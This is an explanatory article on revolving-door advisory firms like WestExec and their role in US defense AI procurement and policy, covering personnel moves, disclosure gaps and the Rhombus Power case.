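# Revolving-door advisory firms and their influence on national security AI policy

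## What are strategic advisory firms, and how did they come to defense AI?

A strategic advisory firm is a consultancy, often founded by former senior officials, that advises companies on government and geopolitics, usually without registering as a lobbyist. The early American firms helped banks and consumer brands with problems abroad. In the past decade, some firms have also begun advising defense AI companies, which sell artificial intelligence software or AI-enabled weapons to the military. Many of these companies rely on venture capital (investors' money in exchange for shares) until the Pentagon becomes a steady customer.

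The advisers have usually held posts in the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or the White House, and many return to government. This movement between government posts and the private organizations they affect is called the revolving door. It matters for AI policy because someone who helps a company sell targeting software may, a year or two later, help decide what the military buys or how it must test the product first.

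### How the firms earn their money

Clients pay a regular fee, called a retainer, for advice on call, or a project fee for a single piece of work, such as a crisis exercise for a company's board or a background check on a business an investor wants to buy. WestExec Advisors, the Washington firm mentioned most often in accounts of defense AI, also offers emerging technology companies strategies for growing in the public sector.

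Client lists are confidential, so much of what outsiders know about the money comes from the disclosure forms that advisers file on entering government. The Intercept (2021) found that Ely Ratner, who went from WestExec to a Pentagon post on China policy, reported $11,450 from the firm, most of it "passive retainer". Ratner earned more than $400,000 at a think tank while doing this work. Chris Inglis, later the national cyber director, earned $15,000 from WestExec. These sums are small, but they are the pay of part-time advisers and don't show what the partners earned or what the clients paid.

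Some of the money comes from investing. WestExec had a partnership with Pine Island Capital Partners, a private investment group, and Antony Blinken, one of WestExec's founders, advised Pine Island and owned part of it. Through another WestExec partner, the Silicon Valley venture firm Ridgeline, Blinken invested in young companies working on drones, robots and AI. Investing gives an adviser a financial stake in whether the Pentagon buys from a company, whereas a retainer is paid whether or not the client wins a contract. WestExec did not answer The Intercept's questions about these arrangements. A White House spokesperson said the officials' private work was "part of a broad and diverse skill set".

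### Advisers, lobbyists, lawyers and think tanks

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military, and the Japanese investor SoftBank each used both an advisory firm and a lobbying firm, and only the lobbying firm had to report what they paid. Both were clients of the advisory firm WestExec for at least a few years. POLITICO's *Dem-leaning WestExec Advisors lost big-name clients since the election* (2025), citing anonymous sources, reported that they left after the 2024 election and signed with Miller Strategies, the lobbying firm of the Trump fundraiser Jeff Miller. Using Miller Strategies' disclosures, Sludge (2026) put Palantir's 2025 spending there at $690,000 and SoftBank's at $720,000.

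WestExec told POLITICO that it is not a lobbying firm, that it employs former officials from both parties, and that it has grown every year no matter who held the White House. A person familiar with the firm said Palantir's departure was mutual. Palantir declined to comment, and SoftBank did not respond.

In practice the firm stops short of contacting officials for its clients. "We'll tell you who to go talk to," a WestExec staff member told the journalist Jonathan Guyer in 2020, adding that the firm would not go in on the client's behalf or arrange the introduction. Critics doubt that the firm keeps to this limit. They use the term "shadow lobbying" for paid influence work that falls outside the legal definition of lobbying. *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, an October 2026 investigation by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), applies the term to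 WestExec's help for the company Rhombus Power.

Law firms sell legal advice, but several large ones in Washington also run registered lobbying practices. Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld earned $65.4 million from lobbying in 2025, according to NOTUS's *Trump 2.0 Shakes Up K Street Power Balance*. There is no comparable public figure for advisory firms. One of them, WestExec, says non-disclosure agreements protect its client list, according to Good Morning America's *Watchdogs urge transparency as executives from powerful DC firm floated for Biden*.

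Think tanks publish research and are funded largely by donations, but the same people often work at both think tanks and advisory firms. Michèle Flournoy, WestExec's best-known founder, became chief executive of the Center for a New American Security in 2014, and by Guyer's count defense contractors gave that think tank at least $3.8 million during her tenure. One person can therefore argue publicly for a policy as a scholar and privately advise a company that would profit from it. Flournoy told Guyer that she takes positions because she believes they are in the US interest, and that her views are "solely my own".

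### From Kissinger Associates to WestExec

Guyer credits Henry Kissinger, secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, with pioneering the model. Kissinger Associates opened in 1982, and its clients included American Express and Coca-Cola. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to Ford and to the first President Bush, started the Scowcroft Group in the 1990s. Madeleine Albright, William Cohen and Condoleezza Rice later opened their own firms.

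The Carlyle Group is a private equity firm, which means it buys whole companies. In the 1990s it owned arms makers while Frank Carlucci, a defense secretary under Reagan, was its chairman. Carlyle's partners profited when the companies it owned rose in value. WestExec borrowed a little from both this model and Kissinger's, which was to sell advice for a fee.

The idea for WestExec came from Sergio Aguirre and Nitin Chadda, two officials little known outside Washington. Aguirre had been chief of staff to the ambassador to the United Nations, and Chadda had advised Defense Secretary Ash Carter. Both were looking for work after Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 election. Chadda noticed that the most recent senior officials had not yet started consultancies, and the pair approached Flournoy, who had run Pentagon policy from 2009 to 2012. She agreed on condition that they find a second prominent former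 official, and they recruited Blinken, a former deputy secretary of state who became secretary of state in 2021.

WestExec Advisors announced itself in February 2018. Its principals included Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, and two former deputy directors of the CIA. Several veterans of the George W. Bush administration were senior advisers. The firm is named after the closed street beside the West Wing of the White House.

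That May, in The Intercept's *Former Obama Officials Help Silicon Valley Pitch the Pentagon*, Flournoy compared WestExec to older advisory firms: "Think Scowcroft Group, Kissinger, RiceHadleyGates, Albright, but my generation." She described the staff as people recently out of government, "mostly deputies, who have current knowledge, expertise, contacts, networks". Part of their job was to help technology companies work out how to sell to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the police. WestExec was selling recent experience rather than a famous name like Kissinger's. That experience becomes outdated faster, but a company new to Washington needs it more.

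Several firms now compete in this trade, and party labels fit them loosely:

- Albright Stonebridge Group and The Asia Group have mostly Democratic roots.
- Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel grew out of the George W. Bush administration, although Robert Gates also served Obama as defense secretary.
- American Global Strategies belongs to Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term.
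- Beacon Global Strategies has had founders from both parties, and The Cohen Group bears the name of a Republican who ran the Pentagon for Bill Clinton.

WestExec sold a minority stake in 2021, and later a majority, to Teneo, a consultancy for chief executives. It has since hired Emma Doyle, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House.

Former officials are still founding new firms. Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defense secretary, launched Clarion Strategies in June 2025 with a pitch to clients that mentioned AI and unmanned systems. Responsible Statecraft's *Bidenites make soft landing in heart of lucrative war industry* reports that some senators consider this kind of work lobbying; Austin had said in 2021 that he had "no intent to be a lobbyist". Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency who sits on OpenAI's board, opened the Nakasone Group in August 2026.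 *Nakasone Unveils National Security Advisory Firm* (Edwards, 2026) lists services including cyber defense, travel protection and digital security for families, but not help selling to the Pentagon. A firm named after a general does not necessarily broker defense AI.

### How the Pentagon buys technology

The Pentagon's biggest suppliers are the prime contractors, established arms makers that contract with it directly. Five of them (Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman) receive about a third of its contract spending, according to *The rise of the military-technology complex* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Newer contractors are still much smaller. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) counted $76 billion in contract revenue for Lockheed in fiscal year 2025, compared with $912 million for Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, and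 $903 million for Palantir. Anduril and Palantir have grown much faster than most contractors.

In 2015 Ash Carter opened the Defense Innovation Unit near Google's headquarters in California, to sign deals with technology companies in months instead of years. The unit describes a problem, companies respond with short papers, slides and demonstrations, and the unit picks one or more companies. It relies heavily on other transaction agreements, which are contracts exempt from most standard purchasing rules, including the main statute on competition. Even ownership of the software is negotiable. A short amendment to the 2016 defense authorization act made these agreements far more valuable by letting a company with a successful prototype go straight into production without competing again. Spending through them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, Toh and Ayoub report,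 though most of the money has gone to the large prime contractors.

A prototype award pays for a trial and then ends, while a "program of record" has its own line in the defense budget and usually receives money year after year. The industry calls the gap between them the Valley of Death, where a young company has a working product but no lasting customer.

Nobody knows how many companies fail there. In 2024 the Pentagon committed over $16 billion to prototype agreements and only $2 billion to production agreements, but the gap exaggerates the failures by an unknown amount because it leaves out prototypes that lead to a standard production contract. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, found that the department does not track those prototypes. Ten of the 18 weapon systems in the GAO sample planned to take that route.

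To get across, a company needs a military user who asks for the product, an office willing to put it in a budget request, a contracting officer who will sign, and a Congress that leaves the money in. They all work on different timetables. The Pentagon also drafts its budget more than a year before the money arrives, which is a long wait for a company spending its investors' money.

A former official can tell such a company which office has funds, what a requirement has to look like and whose objection will block it. Much of this is know-how that any retired contracting officer could teach, but some of it is access, such as a serving general who will return the former official's call. The firms' descriptions of themselves emphasize the know-how and critics worry about the access, but a client paying a retainer buys both and has little reason to separate them.

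Simpler purchasing may not reduce the demand for advisory firms. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to favor the flexible methods when buying software, but GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found no real increase in their use by December. Even with fewer rules, former officials might have as much work, since a looser process leaves more to the judgment of individuals they may know.

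### Project Maven and Google's withdrawal

Robert Work launched Project Maven in 2017, while he was deputy defense secretary. The project's software was meant to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage, and Google was one of the contractors. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested, and the company announced it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Work, by then a principal at WestExec, said he was "alarmed" by the decision and accused the employees of creating "an enormous moral hazard".

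The Intercept described WestExec's people as deeply involved in Maven. Flournoy rejected this in her interview with Guyer: "WestExec has done no work on Project Maven. Period." The documented ties are Robert Work's earlier job and a partnership between WestExec and Jigsaw, Google's in-house think tank, which a Jigsaw spokesperson described as information sharing. Flournoy said in 2018 that Google was not a client "yet".

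The market for go-betweens already existed when Google left Maven. The Defense Innovation Unit was three years old, and WestExec had launched months before. But the episode showed the Pentagon that it could not count on the largest technology companies, whose engineers could make military work embarrassing. Palantir, Anduril and Amazon continued working on Maven. It is now a program of record, and the department plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 on the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that grew out of it. Google dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025 and agreed in 2026 to supply AI for classified networks.

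In the meantime there was room for younger companies that wanted military customers but had few people who knew how a budget line is created. Advisory firms could help them with that. Any estimate of how much business this brought the firms is a guess, because they do not publish their revenue by client.

### Ties, influence and misconduct

William Hartung, an arms control expert at the Center for International Policy, told The Intercept in 2018 that the revolving door "can lead to distorted policy decisions". Testing that claim requires distinguishing ties from influence and misconduct. A tie is a relationship that someone can document, such as a job, fee, shareholding or board seat. Influence means the tie changed a decision. Misconduct means someone broke a law or an ethics rule. Influence can be lawful, and an official can break a disclosure rule without affecting any decision.

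Guyer found that Boston Consulting Group's defense business increased twentyfold while Flournoy was a senior adviser to the firm, from $1.6 million in contracts in 2013 to $32 million three years later. This growth would be evidence of her influence only if it outpaced that of similar consultancies without such an adviser. Nothing in the figures points to misconduct.

Critics suspect effects in three areas, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

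Some people suspect that those with a financial stake in defense AI exaggerate what rivals, above all China, can do. An alarming speech by an investor is weak evidence of this, because people who already fear China are the most likely to invest in weapons. Better evidence would be a change in someone's view after they acquired a stake, or a consistent gap between the assessments of advisers with stakes and those of equally well-informed experts without them. Repeated forecasting errors that favored the forecaster's company would also be some evidence.

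The most common evidence of influence on contracts is that a company hired a retired general and then won an award. This is also the weakest evidence, because good companies attract both generals and contracts. It would mean more if comparable companies without such hires did worse, or if emails and audits showed that a former official intervened and a buyer then changed its decision. Confidential client lists make this hard to check, so a lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

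Safety rules include the tests a system must pass before use and the limits on weapons that select their own targets. If a rule was loosened while industry figures held office, it takes drafts, meeting records or testimony from people in the room to show that they caused the change. The administration may have wanted looser rules anyway and appointed people who agreed. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing what officials without industry ties were proposing at the same time.

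## Who has moved between government, advisory firms, investors and AI companies?

Job changes are the easiest ties to document, because companies announce hires and governments publish appointments. Since 2024, former officials from both parties have joined OpenAI, Palantir and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, or set up advisory firms. Investors and technology executives have meanwhile taken senior posts at the Pentagon and the White House.

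### From government to AI companies

Dan Driscoll resigned as Army secretary in September 2026, after 18 months in the job. Two months later OpenAI hired him as senior counselor for national security modernization, a newly created role. He will advise governments and companies, particularly in allied countries, on using AI for security, and help OpenAI's staff understand what military and intelligence customers need.

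As Army Secretary, Driscoll promoted cheap battlefield drones, cut red tape for the companies developing them and pushed the military to buy commercial software instead of custom-built systems, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*. The software policy helps every commercial supplier, not only OpenAI, so it is poor evidence that Driscoll had a future employer in mind.

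Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Fortune that OpenAI hires prominent officials to strengthen its relationship and business with the government. Driscoll did not respond to Fortune, but said in OpenAI's announcement that he was joining to help the United States and its allies use the technology responsibly. He reportedly left the Pentagon after clashes with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, so he may have less access there than his old title suggests. That would matter less for work with allied governments.

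Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, about four months after he stepped down as head of the National Security Agency. Later that year OpenAI agreed to combine its systems with Anduril's data on drone threats. Rogelberg does not report that Nakasone had a role in the deal.

Two other moves began in Congress. Christian Brose, once Republican staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, is chief strategy officer at Anduril. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, left Congress in 2024 and joined Palantir a few months later to run its defense business. These committees write the annual defense authorization act, so their members and staff learn how military programs get approved.

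Brose ran the Senate committee's staff when Congress passed the amendment that lets a successful prototype go into production without a new competition. The change suits companies like Anduril, but Anduril was founded in 2017, more than a year after the amendment became law, so nobody can have written it with Anduril in mind.

Chris Vieson is a former staff director of the House committee. Responsible Statecraft's *31 ex-lawmakers, staffers joined military firms in past 10 years* reports that he is a registered lobbyist for Saronic, which makes unmanned boats, while serving on a commission that advises Congress on the future of the Navy. The commission plans to look at wider use of unmanned systems. Vieson has also lobbied for Andreessen Horowitz, and his clients are public because he is registered.

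A few former officials run start-ups themselves. Brian Carbaugh, a former CIA officer, co-founded the data analytics company Andesite and is now its chief executive (Bloomberg Law, *Tech-Savvy Spies Step Out of the Shadows and Into the Boardroom*, 2026).

### From government to investors

Anne Neuberger was President Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technologies. She began advising Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) part-time in the summer of 2025 and joined full-time in June 2026 as its first head of global affairs. The firm says she will lead its work with allied nations on AI and defense modernization, and advise the companies it invests in on foreign policy and regulation. Co-founder Ben Horowitz told Axios that nobody else at the firm had relationships with governments at her level (*Anne Neuberger joins a16z to lead global affairs*).

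The hire crossed party lines. Horowitz and his co-founder Marc Andreessen backed Trump in 2024, and a Biden executive order on AI that Neuberger had worked on seems to have been their breaking point with the administration. Neuberger suggested to Axios that she had reservations about the order at the time, because it dealt with AI's risks and largely ignored its benefits. Memos or former colleagues could confirm whether she argued this inside the White House, which would show that she held the view before taking the job. Otherwise, the job may have influenced her memory.

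Brett McGurk, Biden's top Middle East adviser, became a venture partner at Lux Capital, an investor in Anduril, three weeks after leaving the government. Omar Gallaga, a technology journalist, told the public radio program Texas Standard that joining a venture firm lets a former official bet on several technologies the government might buy. Unlike someone who works for a single company, an investor in a dozen defense start-ups doesn't need any particular one to succeed, and can benefit from a bigger budget for the whole sector or looser purchasing rules.

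### From government to advisory firms

Lloyd Austin launched Clarion Strategies in June 2025, less than six months after he left the Pentagon. He had sat on the board of the arms maker Raytheon before becoming defense secretary. His colleagues at Clarion include Denis McDonough, who was Biden's secretary of veterans affairs, and Julianne Smith, a former ambassador to NATO. Ely Ratner advised WestExec, ran Asia policy at the Pentagon and then joined Clarion.

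Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Rick Scott, a Republican, both members of the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Austin that June. They asked whether his decisions in office might have benefited companies that were now his clients, and urged him to publish a client list. Without that list, nobody outside the firm can answer their question. Responsible Statecraft points out that Trump had made such moves easier on his first day back in office by revoking Biden's stricter ethics order, and the main beneficiaries in 2025 were officials Biden had appointed.

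Other Biden appointees moved into roles across the defense business. Doug Bush, who had run Army purchasing, founded a consultancy that advises on government contracts and legislative strategy. Derek Chollet, Austin's chief of staff, joined a new geopolitical center at JPMorganChase. Gabe Camarillo, a former under secretary of the Army, took charge of a $2 billion defense technology budget at the contractor KBR. Little of this work is specific to AI, so a list of every departing official would overstate the AI industry's connections.

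WestExec has recruited three generals in 2026:

- Kenneth McKenzie led US forces in the Middle East until 2022.
- James Hecker commanded US air forces in Europe and NATO's Allied Air Command.
- Sean Gainey, who joined in July, ran the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command and, before that, the Pentagon's joint office for countering drones.

Gainey's new job is the closest match to his old one, because WestExec Advisors lists counter-drone systems among the subjects he will advise on. He said he wanted to help clients understand the defense environment and bring useful capabilities to the people who need them. When WestExec announced McKenzie and Hecker, its co-founder Nitin Chadda emphasized the firm's work helping investors find and vet possible deals. A general at an advisory firm may therefore be influencing which start-ups get private money, well before any of them approaches the Pentagon.

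### Into government from industry

The Biden administration appointed several WestExec advisers, including Antony Blinken as secretary of state. It also kept on Mike Brown, a former chief executive of the software company Symantec, as head of the Defense Innovation Unit. In 2021 Brown argued that the military needed more partnerships with Silicon Valley and called for "more cross-pollination", with people from technology companies entering government and then leaving, according to The Intercept. He later became a partner at Shield Capital, a venture firm that invests in national security start-ups.

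Trump's second administration has appointed people from investment firms and defense AI companies to posts that bear directly on military technology. In July 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists listed several of them:

- Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, co-founded and ran a private equity firm, Cerberus, that invests heavily in companies with Pentagon contracts.
- Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, came from Anduril.
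- Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, was an executive at Scale AI, which prepares data and builds AI tools for the military. He had also been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term.
- Michael Dodd, the assistant defense secretary for critical technologies, is a venture capital adviser. He has told industry that for companies that move quickly "the Department's checkbook is open".
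- David Sacks, a venture capitalist who invests in defense technology, co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. This is a panel of outside experts, so his is an advisory role.

Emil Michael, a former Uber executive and technology investor, became under secretary for research and engineering, the Pentagon's senior technology post, in May 2025. Cameron Stanley, who previously worked for Amazon's cloud business, is the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. In March 2026, Stanley said at a Palantir showcase that the company's Maven Smart System was now in use across the Pentagon.

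Past interests like these may no longer be current, since appointees often have to sell holdings or stay out of decisions about a former employer. They also do not show which is the cause and which is the effect.

The table lists the main moves. For officials still in government, it gives the latest month in which a source places them in the post.

| Person | Government role | Private role | Dates |
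|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Driscoll | Army secretary (Trump) | Senior counselor, OpenAI | Left September 2026, hired November 2026 |
| Anne Neuberger | Deputy national security adviser (Biden) | Head of global affairs, Andreessen Horowitz | Part-time from summer 2025, full-time June 2026 |
| Paul Nakasone | Head of the National Security Agency (Trump, Biden) | Board member, OpenAI; founder, Nakasone Group | June 2024; August 2026 |
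| Mike Gallagher | House member (Republican) | Head of defense business, Palantir | 2024 |
| Christian Brose | Senate committee staff director (Republican) | Chief strategy officer, Anduril | Left the Senate in 2018 |
| Lloyd Austin | Defense secretary (Biden) | Raytheon board before; founder of Clarion Strategies after | Clarion from June 2025 |
| Ely Ratner | Assistant defense secretary (Biden) | WestExec before; Clarion Strategies after | Clarion from 2025 |
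| Brett McGurk | White House Middle East coordinator (Biden) | Venture partner, Lux Capital | Early 2025 |
| Kenneth McKenzie, James Hecker | Generals | Principals, WestExec | 2026 |
| Sean Gainey | Lieutenant general | Principal, WestExec | July 2026 |
| Steve Feinberg | Deputy defense secretary (Trump) | Co-founder and former chief executive, Cerberus | In government July 2026 |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary for research and engineering (Trump) | Uber executive, investor | Took office May 2025 |
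| Michael Obadal | Under secretary of the Army (Trump) | Anduril | In government July 2026 |
| Michael Kratsios | Science and technology adviser (Trump) | Scale AI executive | In government July 2026 |
| David Sacks | Co-chair, science advisers' council (Trump) | Venture capitalist | In the role July 2026 |
| Cameron Stanley | Chief digital and AI officer (Trump) | Amazon's cloud business | In government March 2026 |

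### How many people make these moves?

No one keeps a register of these moves, and the law does not require the Pentagon to track whether former officials retire or take another job. Each published count therefore comes from someone who chose a group of officials and a group of employers and looked for matches.

The most careful attempt to count these moves is GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021). GAO matched personnel records for the nearly 1.5 million people who left the Defense Department from 2014 through 2019 with tax records to see who worked for 14 major contractors in 2019. Of those who left, 100,660 had been senior officials or acquisition officials (those who manage programs and sign contracts). The contractors employed 1,718 of them, or 1.7 percent, compared with 2.5 percent of everyone else who had left.

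So the officials with the most say over spending were somewhat less likely than other leavers to work for these companies. This is only limited reassurance, because one of the 14, FedEx, has plenty of jobs for veterans who never worked on weapons contracts, and many retiring generals may not want another job. About 94 percent of the 1,718 were acquisition officials, many of them in the middle ranks, and only 75 were generals or admirals. A captain who handled contracts and now works on schedules at Raytheon counts the same as a retired general on its board.

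GAO also asked the companies for their own lists. The ten that supplied data reported 816 such employees, while the government's records showed 1,149. Company systems often don't record which agency an employee came from, and no rule requires them to. A count based on company records could therefore miss more than a quarter of these employees.

GAO's figures are of limited use for defense AI because its sample included no AI start-ups. The auditors took the largest of the firms with more than $500 million in Pentagon contracts in 2019, which gave them the big arms makers, FedEx and two drug distributors. Only someone in government could run the same match today for Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI, because tax records are confidential.

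*Pentagon Alchemy*, a 2023 report from Senator Warren's office, found 672 cases in 2022 in which the 20 largest defense contractors had former officials, military officers, members of Congress or senior congressional staff working for them as lobbyists, board members or executives. Around nine in ten were lobbyists. POGO's *Brass Parachutes* used a similar approach and found 645 cases for 2018, but the two totals are too close to show growth. Both reports count cases rather than people, so a lobbyist who represents three of the contractors appears three times. They also depend heavily on lobbying registrations, so they tend to miss people who advise companies without registering.

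The highest rate, 81 percent, comes from the smallest group, the 32 four-star generals and admirals who retired between June 2018 and July 2023. Hartung (2023), writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of US military spending, found that 26 of them went to work for the arms industry in some capacity, including as consultants and financiers. The total number of retirees is known in this case, but few other employers would value 35 years of military experience, and it is hard to say how unusual 81 percent is without knowing what other senior officials do after retiring.

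In December 2023, The New York Times reported that at least 50 former Pentagon and national security officials were working in defense-related venture capital or private equity. Most had left government in the previous five years. González cites the figure in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* as a sign that the defense industry is shifting toward Silicon Valley. Some of the 50 were advisers rather than full-time investors. Reporters found them one by one, so 50 is a minimum. A newer dataset by the finance researcher Eliet-Doillet has more than 400 officials in venture capital, though a wider search may explain as much of the difference as any real increase.

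*The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition* (Mecklin, August 2026), the most recent count, identifies 31 people who served on the House and Senate Armed Services Committees between 2015 and 2025 and later worked for military contractors or lobbied for them. Twenty-one were members of Congress and ten were senior staff. Their employers include the prime contractors as well as newer companies such as Palantir and Anduril, so 31 is not a count of moves into AI.

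Mecklin calls the project "anything but comprehensive", since it leaves out the Pentagon, the armed forces and the State and Energy Departments. He also doesn't say how many members and senior staff left the committees over the decade. Thirty-one would be a startling share of 60 departures, but only about a tenth of 300. Mecklin told Responsible Statecraft that companies trying to enter defense contracting gain a lot from hiring people who know how Congress funds it, which is plausible whatever the total.

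### What the counts miss

Counts of officials who leave the Pentagon for defense firms depend mostly on definitions, so quoting only one can make the revolving door look rare or routine. POGO found at least 36 such officials in 2021, and GAO counted 1,718 over six years of departures, or nearly 300 a year. Both can be right, because POGO's figure is a minimum, while GAO searched personnel and tax records and found mostly mid-level acquisition officials.

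None of the counts compares companies that hired former officials with similar companies that didn't, so they can't be used to test for influence. The totals also don't separate former officials who had bought a company's products from those who had never dealt with it. GAO tried to address this second problem in 2008, when it estimated that at least 422 former officials could have been working on contracts that their old agency, office or command was responsible for. A similar estimate for AI companies would be more useful than another list of names.

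All of them also look only at people leaving government, so they would miss the moves Feinberg, Obadal and Kratsios made into it. They would also miss a serving official's links to a contractor, whether or not those links helped the contractor win work. Davis and Faturechi (2026), in *The Pentagon gave $350 million in contracts to a firm closely tied*, describe a company with close links to a senior figure in the department and ask whether those links helped it win the contracts.

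Advisory firms are the largest gap in the public record of these moves. It is clear which company benefits when a retired general joins Anduril, but when one joins WestExec or Clarion, a researcher can't tell whether the work is for a drone maker, a bank or an airline. Even the tax records that GAO used would show only that Austin works for Clarion.

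## What does an advisory firm do for a defense AI company?

Advisory firms rarely name their clients and almost never describe what they do for them. One of the fullest accounts of this work is about Rhombus Power, a California company that sells AI software to the US military and its allies. In October 2026, POGO published an investigation of the company based on emails, military assessments, and the accounts of former employees and government officials. According to these sources, a dozen prominent national security figures were associated with Rhombus, WestExec helped it, and some of its military users doubted its product.

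Rhombus has two main products. Guardian helps Pentagon staff plan budgets. Ambient, which the company sells as a "digital nervous system", predicts events such as missile launches and military incursions, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump's Defense Department*. A contract for one product, or a failure of it, is not evidence about the quality of the other.

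### Finding the right officials and preparing the pitch

A start-up with a working product first has to find out who in the Pentagon can buy it. In 2018 WestExec offered clients "stakeholder mapping" on its website, The Intercept reported. This generally means working out which officials can approve, pay for or block a purchase, and what each of them cares about. For prediction software, the list might include the analysts who use it every day, the budget staff who have to find the money, and the commander in charge of them all. The evidence for this service is the firm's own description, since the maps are private advice.

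An advisory firm also helps shape the company's pitch. A retired officer can tell engineers which military problem their software might solve and how a command would describe it. When Sean Gainey, the former Army missile defense chief, joined WestExec in July 2026, he said in a statement published by the firm that he wanted to help clients "anticipate the needs of the national security community." POGO reviewed emails that link Rhombus's sales pitch to WestExec's work. Rhombus promoted itself on the sidelines of a security summit in Singapore, at a White House event, on CNN and to visitors at its Palo Alto headquarters. WestExec did not necessarily write or check every claim in the pitch.

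Former generals and people with political connections introduced Rhombus's chief executive, Anshu Roy, to potential buyers, and POGO reports that WestExec helped the company pitch directly to senior officers. This seems to conflict with what a WestExec staff member told Guyer in 2020, that the firm tells clients whom to see but does not arrange the introduction. Both accounts could be accurate, because a firm can prepare a client for a meeting with a general without arranging the meeting. The general would have trouble telling whether the firm had arranged it. The people who introduced Roy may also have been acting as Rhombus's own advisers.

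Rempfer, the POGO reporter, suggested in Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) that a government official finds the idea of a strategic adviser "not as terrifying", presumably compared with a lobbyist. Rhombus also used lobbyists. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Rhombus Power* names two of them, including Jeffrey Merrifield, a former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Their names are public because lobbyists must file quarterly reports. No such reports cover WestExec's work with Rhombus.

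Rhombus could also reach officials without an advisory firm. It was the lead sponsor of a June 2025 AI exhibition in Washington run by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in AI (SCSP, 2025). Roy gave a keynote there alongside Christopher Miller, who ran the Pentagon at the end of Trump's first term. Dan Driscoll, then Army secretary, urged companies at the event to "become rich off selling to the United States Army". The next month Roy attended the launch of the administration's AI plan at the White House, according to a Rhombus Power (2025) press release. Because Rhombus had these other ways to meet officials, it is hard to credit any particular meeting to WestExec.

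### Lending a name and publishing articles

A young company has little reputation of its own, so it relies on the reputations of its advisers. An officer who has never heard of Rhombus may assume that a famous general examined the software closely before endorsing it. An adviser may have done so, or may have seen only demonstrations and the company's own figures.

Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan until 2010, is a Rhombus adviser. In a 2023 Foreign Policy article under a joint byline with Roy, the company's chief executive, he argued that Rhombus had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the US national security establishment, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. McChrystal also wrote that the data helped predict an opponent's next move with "previously unimaginable confidence".

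A subtler case is *AI Is Already at War*, which Flournoy (2023) published in Foreign Affairs in October 2023. She wrote that US Strategic Command, which oversees nuclear forces, was using Rhombus software to help warn of movements of nuclear-armed missiles. These movements had often gone undetected before. She disclosed her tie to the company in the same sentence, referring to "Rhombus Power (where I am an adviser)". She also disclosed that she had previously advised Shield AI, a drone maker.

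The disclosure is clear, and many opinion writers offer less. But readers can't tell from the word "adviser" whether the company paid her, whether she owned shares, or whether her own firm also worked for it. The article does not mention WestExec. Foreign Affairs (2023) introduced Flournoy as the firm's co-founder and managing partner when she appeared on its podcast the following month, so her role was public. Someone who read only the article would still have had to look up her role and then guess that the firm might have an interest in the subject.

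Another passage has no disclosure. Flournoy wrote that the Air Force was beginning to use AI to allocate resources, and described a platform that could show how adding a squadron of F-35 fighters would affect personnel, bases and costs. She didn't name the maker. The description closely matches Guardian, which the Air Force had been paying Rhombus for since 2020. If she meant Guardian, readers learned of her tie to one Rhombus product but not the other.

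Some of her proposals would help companies like Rhombus. She called for flexible funding, a corps of buyers trained to purchase commercial technology, and bridge money for pilot projects not yet in the budget. She also called for stronger testing and said the Pentagon should require suppliers to disclose where their training data came from. Those rules would cost suppliers money and could expose weak products, so it would be unfair to treat the article as an advertisement. The article does not show how far her work for AI companies shaped her views, though she told Guyer that they were "solely my own".

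### Asking for help with a contract in trouble

Roy turned to Flournoy when a Rhombus deal was in jeopardy at Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees the elite units of all the services. "I need your help getting fully funded at SOCOM," he wrote in an email that POGO quotes, adding that "it would be best if you talked to the Commander".

Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief, was running WestExec and advising Rhombus. Contracting officers usually sign contracts, but commanders set priorities and can ask their staff why a program has no money. A call to a commander from someone of Flournoy's standing might therefore reopen a decision that people lower down had already made.

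The email is good evidence of how much Roy valued the access of WestExec's head, but it doesn't show that she made the call or that the commander did anything as a result. Roy was still asking her for the kind of help that a WestExec staff member had told Guyer the firm did not provide. WestExec's general position is that it does not lobby.

Military officials warned Rhombus staff, including Roy, several times to stop going around the official contracting channels. Those channels exist partly to give competing suppliers the same information and hearing, and they protect the people who test a product from pressure by someone their boss knows. Staff in at least one command believed the company was using its relationships with senior leaders to cover up its product's failures. The warnings were not findings that anyone broke the law, and companies and commanders routinely meet for legitimate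 reasons.

The staff's suspicion about Rhombus's motives is weaker evidence than their warnings. Military staff can be too skeptical of new software, and a company that believes its product works has an honest reason to appeal over their heads. The quality of the software is therefore central to judging whether Roy was trying to get past a slow bureaucracy or asking a well-known adviser to help overrule people who had found that the product wasn't good.

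### How good were the predictions?

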